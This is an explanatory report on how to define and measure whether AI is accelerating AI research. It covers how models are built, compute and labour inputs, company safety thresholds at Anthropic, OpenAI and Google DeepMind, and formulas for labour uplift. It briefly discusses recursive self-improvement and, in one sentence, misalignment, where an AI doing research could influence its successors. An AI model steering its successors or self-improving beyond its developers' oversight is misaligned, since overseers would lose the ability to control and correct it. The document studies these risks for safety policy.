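# Defining and measuring whether AI is accelerating AI research and development

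## How AI systems are built and where AI can help

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing new AI systems, which includes developing ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data and training models. Until a few years ago, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a good part of it, especially the coding. AI R&D automation is the share of this work that AI systems do instead of people. AI R&D acceleration means that AI capabilities improve faster than in a stated earlier period because AI does or assists the research. Automation can increase without acceleration. For example, a company could use AI for nearly all its programming and still release better models no sooner than before, if programming was never what limited its progress.

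METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months in 2026 investigating whether AI development was accelerating at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know something about how a company builds a model and what resources that uses.

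### From an idea to a finished model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The model acquires its abilities during training, when an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on an enormous number of examples. Developers do not program these abilities by hand. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

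Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, splits the work of building AI into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Agents brought AI into both kinds of work. An agent is a model inside extra software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, run programs, read the output and continue through many steps without a person typing each one. In the chatbot period that began in 2023, Anthropic's staff copied short snippets from a chat window into a text editor. By mid-2026, their agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

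Work on a new model starts with ideas about what might improve it, such as a change to the network's design or a new kind of training data. There are more ideas than anyone can test, so someone has to choose among them. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and at judging their results. AI has taken over less of this than of any other part of the job. However, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

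Anthropic ran a test closer to daily practice. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, choosing them because the researcher's decision left room for improvement. It showed Claude models only what came before each moment and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably more informative than either figure alone.

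The next step is writing code for the model, the experiments and the systems that run them. Agents have made the most progress at this step. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while engineers set the goal and reviewed the output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, where people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those users came from many occupations, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI researchers, but it is consistent with Anthropic's description of its own work.

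Researchers usually try an idea on small models first, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. An agent can write the experiment, launch it, fix it when it crashes and plot the results. In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week or so. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which is a common risk with small experiments.

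Meanwhile, other staff prepare the training data. They collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. This work can be slow and laborious. Other AI models help by generating some of the training data, known as "synthetic" data. In distillation, a "student" model learns directly from the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model.

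The next stage is pre-training, the large run in which a model acquires its broad knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People monitor these runs for signs of failure and intervene, often by rule of thumb. Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI does this work. In an anecdote from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the problem with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Agents can shorten delays like this, but the computation itself still takes weeks or months.

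Pre-training yields a base model, which developers refine in post-training. A central technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For some tasks, human preferences determine which outputs are good. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can determine this, so the model can practise on many problems without a person marking each one. Writing the problems and checks is largely coding, which agents can do, but deciding what to reward is harder to delegate to them. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

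Between rounds of post-training, developers test the model, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model gets a real codebase and bug report, and its fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. Scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A benchmark that is saturated in this way is of little use for telling two good models apart. AI systems can run the tests, chart the results and pick out patterns across many runs, while people decide which results to trust. Developers use what they learn to come up with the next batch of ideas, and in practice all these steps overlap.

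### Labour, compute and effective compute

The process draws on three main inputs. Research labour is the thinking and coding, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the calculation used to test ideas, and training compute is the calculation used to train the model itself. Compute is usually measured in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, uses this unit.

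Labour and experiment compute work as a pair. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers with no chips never learn which of their ideas are any good, and that chips are wasted if nobody has an idea worth testing. One simple formula for this, which Tadepalli uses, is

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is experiment compute. Doubling both doubles progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by about 46%. The exact exponents are open to argument, but any formula of this kind has an awkward consequence for measurement: when a company speeds up while its stock of chips is also growing, some of the speed may come from the chips and not from AI doing research.

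Labour and experiment compute produce better methods. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as multiplying training compute by some factor. Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the weights), is one example. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts Muon's factor at about 2, meaning that a run using it gets about as far as a run with the older rule and twice the compute. Besides better algorithms, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality and training techniques.

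Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers that researchers have found so far. Suppose a company trains its next model with 4 times as much compute as the last one, using methods that are 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. The new model should be roughly as capable as one trained with the old methods on 12 times as much compute as the last model.

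Both numbers are plausible as yearly rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate around 3 times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about 4. These estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because Epoch's concerns training compute, Gundlach's comes from falling prices, and Amodei's is an insider's guess. A gain measured on small models or on one kind of task may also be smaller elsewhere. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown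 about 3 times a year. Because these figures measure spending and cover more than training, they show only roughly how fast training compute grows.

A compute multiplier can make the next large run more effective, and it often makes experiments cheaper. In a study of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2019, OpenAI noted that such gains let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money, much as extra chips would. The results of AI research were therefore speeding up further research to some extent well before AI systems did any of it.

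### The feedback loop

Once AI systems supply research labour, better AI speeds up the research that makes better AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

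The argument supports the direction of the effect but not its speed. The loop could run slowly or gradually stop if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if chips run short. But it could also start before any AI surpasses everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues describe a version that starts with AI systems finding ordinary software improvements, which yield more capable systems that find further improvements. Many copies can work in parallel and around the clock, as long as there is compute to run them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people doing the research. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

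How much the loop can do before then depends a good deal on research taste. If progress comes mainly from choosing the right problems, an AI that only carries out other people's plans is little more than a fast assistant. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. On this view, Claude would let each researcher direct far more work even if it had no taste of its own. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the extra work would be worth doing.

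### Who wants the measurement

To apply their own safety policies, AI companies need to know whether AI is speeding up their research. Several have policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for progress that has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. People with access to the same company can interpret the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. More routinely, measurement can help companies find out whether human reviewers are keeping up with what AI agents produce.

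Governments have to decide what developers must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and how to set regulatory thresholds that will not become outdated as the technology advances. Chan and colleagues argue that these decisions require data, little of which is public. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, cites economic models in which automated research produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate. Forecasters would have some warning if they could detect such an acceleration in its early stages.

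Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much difference it makes inside the company that built it. In September 2026, Anthropic published some internal figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of its AI R&D is AI-led, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the AI-led share. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported, from the same release, that AI-driven R&D took up about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute in one week of July. The 26% and 12% figures need not conflict, because the first is a share of work and the second a share of compute, but a reader who saw only one could get a rather different idea of how far automation had gone.

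## What counts as AI contributing significantly to AI research

A claim that AI contributes significantly to AI research could mean any of four things:

- AI companies use AI in their R&D.
- AI does a large share of that R&D.
- AI makes AI progress faster.
- AI could carry on the R&D without people.

All four claims became more plausible over the same few years, which is probably why people easily confuse them. But each needs different evidence and can be true even if the next is false.

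### Use, share, speed and autonomy

The use of AI in AI research is the easiest to establish, because one example is enough. Anthropic's staff were already using chatbots for coding in 2023, but people still did nearly all of the work.

AI can do a large share of the work without bringing a large gain in speed. According to a summary by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its newly merged code. Anthropic also judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In principle, AI could write most of the code and bring no gain in speed. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers can read only so much in a day, any code beyond that amount has to wait.

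Progress can also speed up substantially while people remain indispensable. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI was not yet producing major advances by itself on the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The four claims don't strictly build on one another, however. An AI system that could do all of the research, but at a hundred times the cost of people, would be autonomous yet speed up progress almost not at all. And if AI did only 1% of the work, but that included a discovery worth as much as doubling training compute, progress would speed up for a while with hardly any automation.

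Published definitions of AI R&D automation differ on whether AI must accelerate progress to count. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". Under this definition, AI that did half the work without accelerating progress would not count as automation. Chan and colleagues apply the term to any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from suggesting hypotheses to running whole teams of artificial researchers, and treat the effect on progress as a separate question. Their definition is more useful for measurement because it allows for automation to increase without progress speeding up.

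### Levels of automation

The most detailed attempt to define the share of work is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate which jobs AI might affect. It is far too coarse for this purpose. For example, one task listed for computer research scientists, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, describes almost everything they do. Epoch AI instead listed over sixty tasks at leading AI companies, such as catching problems during a training run, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

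Anthropic adopted the scale for its own measurements in September 2026, labelling its levels AL0 to AL5. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares them to the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up or polishing a write-up | Work much as before |
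| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
| AL5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, it means work at AL4. No measured work had reached AL5.

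The scale describes who does the work now, not how fast the work goes, so it has no baseline. That makes it easier to apply than any measure of speed, but combining sixty ratings into one number requires awkward choices. If fifty of the tasks rise to AL4 and the other ten, which take up most of the calendar time, stay at AL2, then most tasks are AI-led but the pace of progress may barely have changed. The count also depends on how the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and it divided tasks involving research taste more finely because people disagree about them most.

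Some tasks may also disappear before anyone automates them. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising results, which AI systems might never write if they have better ways of communicating with one another. If AI research becomes very different from human research, a list of tasks based on human work could miss most of it.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A company can produce better ratings by examining records of its staff's work, as Anthropic did. But Claude assigned the levels in Anthropic's case, and outsiders would need access to the same records to check them.

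### Anthropic's threshold

Companies' safety policies need a threshold at which precautions must change, rather than a scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It describes two ways of reaching the threshold for automated R&D.

One is replacement. Anthropic's models would have to be able to substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

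- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities in aggregate to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

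The standard of proof is fairly low, because Anthropic can act on an expectation before it has observed anything, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the standard for speed is high, as a footnote in the policy shows. In Anthropic's illustration, training compute and the efficiency of methods each grow 3-fold in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Over two ordinary years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

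If training compute kept growing at its old rate of 3 times a year, methods would have to supply the remaining factor of

$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3 \times 3 \times 3,$$

which is three ordinary years of improvement in methods in a single year. Doubling the productivity of researchers would almost certainly not be enough, and Anthropic states that it does not mean the same thing.

The threshold has changed several times. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, whether a model could spread and sustain itself without help) but none for AI R&D. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted this threshold to a checkpoint and added one for systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's log of the policy records that the company split the new threshold in two in March 2025. The lower threshold covered AI that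 could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one covered AI that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress.

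The April wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), also dropped the years 2018–2024, leaving only a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. In July, version 3.4 added the second comparison, with the fastest earlier rate. It also required a trend that "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, rather than one that "could lead" to it. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach. Cotra still believed in November that Anthropic had already crossed it, while Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" it.

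### Faster than what?

Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress can depend on the baseline, as in a case the July revision dealt with. Suppose AI capabilities improve by 10 points a year on some index before AI helps with the research. Then there is a chip shortage, and people working without AI could manage only 5 points a year, but AI's help brings the total back to 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was before the shortage. Anthropic could have counted this as a doubling under the April wording, but not under the July wording.

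Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If other factors keep slowing progress as quickly as AI speeds it up, the trend may stay flat. This reasoning is sensible for an alarm about runaway progress. The right way to measure how much AI contributes, though, is to compare against a world without AI, and in this example AI doubles the rate of progress.

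Nobody can observe that comparison. A company would have to estimate how its current staff, with its current chips, would fare without the AI tools they have built their working habits around. A historical baseline at least uses records, but progress changes pace for many reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* illustrates this. The best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The rate of progress had therefore nearly doubled against a baseline from before 2024, and neither of these developments requires AI to have done any of the research.

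Comparing with the fastest earlier rate protects against this, because each ordinary speed-up raises the baseline for the next one. Someone must still judge when AI's contribution became significant, since only years before that point can serve as the baseline. If a company puts that point too late, the baseline will include years in which AI was already helping, which makes a doubling harder to reach. By Globaia's account, METR's baseline for Anthropic ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and people were already using coding agents by the end of that period. If AI was speeding up research a little by then, METR's comparison would slightly understate its total effect.

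Measured acceleration also depends on the measure used. The 2024 acceleration was about 90% on Epoch AI's index but only 40% on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Anthropic illustrates its threshold in effective compute but defines it by "aggregate capabilities", without naming an index, so a company could probably find one respectable measure on which its progress had doubled and another on which it hadn't.

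Estimates also depend on whose progress is counted. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. A company catching up with its rivals can improve very quickly while the field's best models improve at the usual rate. A company's own record is the natural one to use for judging the effect of AI within that company, but the best model from any company matters more for judging how soon the world will have much more capable AI.

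### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Automated Coder

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical, for each dangerous capability it tracks. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. The current levels for AI self-improvement date from April 2025. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI would recognise it by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024.

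In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and it has since used the same levels to classify its models' cybersecurity abilities.

High describes an increase in labour, and a company whose researchers all gained an assistant might still be short of chips. The forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines labour acceleration more exactly. AI accelerates labour 5 times if it helps the company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees run 5 times faster would. The definition assumes that the company spends as much on computation for AI assistance as on salaries, so that unlimited compute can't inflate the figure. Progress would speed up by less than 5 times, because labour is only one input.

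OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a test of the speed of progress, set at a much higher multiple than Anthropic's. Another forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this is too late, because about three years of effective progress could accumulate before the test gave a result. Seven months at 5 times the 2024 rate is nearly three years' worth of progress, so the estimate is reasonable. The objection applies mainly to the speed test, though, because OpenAI could declare a model Critical sooner if it had evidence of a superhuman research agent.

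The post's complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because OpenAI has not defined what makes a new model a generational improvement or how long "several months" is, and it decides for itself whether a model qualifies. The post proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate has passed two months. That would be far easier to check, but it would measure what models can do on a set of test tasks rather than whether research has sped up.

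Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, includes Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning R&D. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions. In the February 2025 version, one level covered models that could accelerate AI development, or already had, until progress was substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (twice as fast, for example). Another covered models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. One objection to a fixed baseline like 2020–2024 is that progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's effect on research, as much of the 2024 speed-up did.

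Google DeepMind (2025) reported sharpening its definitions that September. The April 2026 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework put machine-learning R&D in the same section as misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This grouping makes some sense, because a system that does AI research has many opportunities to influence its successors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the revision, considers it an improvement overall but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

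Forecasters need a milestone they can put a date on more than they need a level that triggers precautions. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

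The definition compares two losses, so it doesn't need a historical baseline. A company can pass the milestone and still employ many engineers, because they are worth having even if AI is worth more. But the definition covers only software engineering, so the company might still depend as much as ever on people to choose experiments. The group has a separate, much more demanding milestone for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

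No company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so forecasters have to infer which it would choose from other evidence. The AI Futures Project partly uses time horizons, but the length required is a guess. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut his median estimate of the required horizon at an 80% success rate from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

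| Definition | Baseline | Unit | Whose R&D | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's levels | None | Degree of automation per task | Leading companies, or one that applies the scale | Expert ratings or work records |
| Anthropic, replacement | Its research staff | Ability and cost | Anthropic | Tests and internal trials |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Expected rate without AI, and fastest earlier rate | Aggregate capabilities | Not specified | A trend plus a judgement about its cause |
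| OpenAI, High | Researchers in 2024 | Equivalent assistants | OpenAI | Staff experience and tests |
| OpenAI, Critical | Progress in 2024 | Time per model generation, or superhuman ability | OpenAI's models | Release record or tests |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress in 2020–2024, or its own teams | Rate of progress, or ability and cost | AI progress generally, or Google teams | A trend or tests |
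| Automated Coder | Human engineers without AI | A company's preference | Any leading company | Inference, since no company will run the test |

### Hard cases

Researchers automated parts of their work long before chatbots. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Automated hyperparameter search tries many settings for a training run, such as how strongly to adjust the weights at each step, and keeps the best ones. Both are natural precedents for the view of some experts at CSET's workshop that AI for research is a mundane extension of existing software tools.

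A comparison with an earlier period doesn't require deciding whether automated search tools count as AI, because researchers already had them then and they affect both sides. Epoch AI's scale does require that decision, because a search program that picks all the settings unattended makes the task AL5 if it counts as AI and AL0 if it counts as ordinary software. The decision also affects a comparison with a world without AI. If automated search counts as AI, it has to be removed from that world, which would make research there slower and AI's contribution larger.

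AI-generated training data causes a different problem. A teacher model that writes examples for a student model is supplying a research material more than doing a researcher's job. Measures based on labour work badly here. If some training methods could not work at all without AI to generate or grade the data, no number of faster employees could make up for its absence, so the labour uplift would be infinite from the day the method appeared, even though staff might be working no faster than before. Anthropic's attribution condition refers to automating research or engineering, so it is unclear whether such a gain qualifies. It makes sense to count the gain as a contribution to progress but exclude it from any figure for how much faster people work.

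AI-designed chips contribute less directly to AI research. Suppose an AI system designs a chip that does 20% more computation for the same money. An AI company that buys it can train larger models and run more experiments, so AI has contributed to AI progress. But the design work took place outside AI R&D, perhaps at another firm, and the benefit is extra compute, which Anthropic's threshold treats as an alternative explanation. Excluding this benefit is reasonable when measuring whether AI is doing a company's research, but it would be a mistake when forecasting the whole feedback loop, because better chips lead to better AI just as better methods do.

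Suppose a company doubles its staff as it adopts AI, keeps its experiment compute constant, and finds that software progress has doubled. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling the staff would have multiplied progress by $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$ without any AI. That leaves a factor of $2 / 1.46 \approx 1.37$ for AI, a gain of 37%, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest 100%. To get the same result without AI, the enlarged staff would have had to work about 1.8 times as fast. In practice, a company may have hired more people because AI made each of them more valuable, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide the credit in that case.

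A company could use AI to triple its code output without making faster progress. Its automation would have risen, perhaps to AL4 for most coding tasks, and it might even prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI, but it would still be far below Anthropic's acceleration threshold. A commenter on a post by METR's Kwa described something similar in product development, where a team can test ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before.

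The same discussion gives an upper limit on the increase in output from faster coding alone. Suppose work other than coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before. Even if coding became instant, people could at most double their output of code, because they would have only twice as much time for the other work. If output triples, some of the extra code must be getting less thought than before, or be worth less, or both. A tripling of code is therefore weak evidence of faster progress, though it is good evidence that AI does a lot of the coding.

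Conversely, AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it, and a definition that requires AI to replace all the researchers would not count this. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research for three years while people still chose the problems, the company would make six years of ordinary progress without meeting that definition. METR (2026) raised this objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating R&D, but found that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which could add to the danger.

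Anthropic's current threshold covers this case, since either replacement or acceleration is enough to meet it. OpenAI's Critical level also has a separate test for speed, although a company could spend years at 3 or 4 times its old pace without meeting it. Even a doubling of pace is quite a late signal for anyone who needs time to prepare. Anthropic's policy allows for adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter precautions.

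## How faster work becomes faster progress

When AI makes one research task ten times faster, AI progress speeds up by much less than ten times. This is because the task is only part of a researcher's work, research also needs chips for experiments, and better methods are only one source of more capable models. For the same reasons, if AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, as METR thinks it probably has at Anthropic, it must have considerably more than doubled the speed of the company's researchers.

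### From tasks to labour

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share $p$ of the time goes to work that becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding 10 times faster. The same week's work now takes 20 + 2 = 22 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

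If AI speeds up only a share $p$ of a job, the whole job can speed up by at most a factor of $1/(1-p)$, so a tenfold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the job. This limit rises as AI can do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of this effect, in which better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

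Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But a researcher who can write code faster will probably write more of it, for instance to try ideas that weren't worth the trouble before. How much the extra code helps depends on how well it can replace other work, such as thinking or reading results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily, as butter and margarine do.

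Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives a formula for someone who divides their time in the best possible way:

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and $g$ is how many times faster an hour of coding has become. $U$ is the labour uplift, or how many times faster people would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives Amdahl's law. If coding took half the time before AI and is now ten times faster, the uplift is 1.8 at $\sigma = 0$, 3.2 at $\sigma = 1$ and 5.5 at $\sigma = 2$. So we can't infer much about how productive researchers have become from coding speed alone.

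Kwa gets around this by starting from the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. The uplift is then about 2.8 for almost any elasticity:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
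|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move their time from coding to other work, so an eightfold rise in code means that each hour of coding became enormously more productive. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest hourly speed-up explains the rise. The two effects roughly cancel when output has grown by a factor near $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the cancellation here is partly luck. Amdahl's law can't describe an eightfold rise, because it allows code output to double at most.

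The estimate depends much more on $\beta$, the share of time spent coding. At $\sigma = 1$ the uplift is $8^{\beta}$, which is 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa chose 50% as roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion, and the more serious objections concern the code itself. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's central figure from that trial, 1.83, reduces it to about 4.4. AI probably also speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. Correcting for both lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

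People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa's formula partly accounts for this by treating each extra piece of code as worth less than the last, but it also assumes that people divide their time sensibly. If they code more because it has become fun, or because managers can see it, the formula overstates the gain. Some of the new code at a company like Anthropic also goes into products, which bring in revenue but do little for research.

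Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably over 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. One reason is that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier. Another is that AI helps with work other than coding. If it made that work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.8 would become 3.2.

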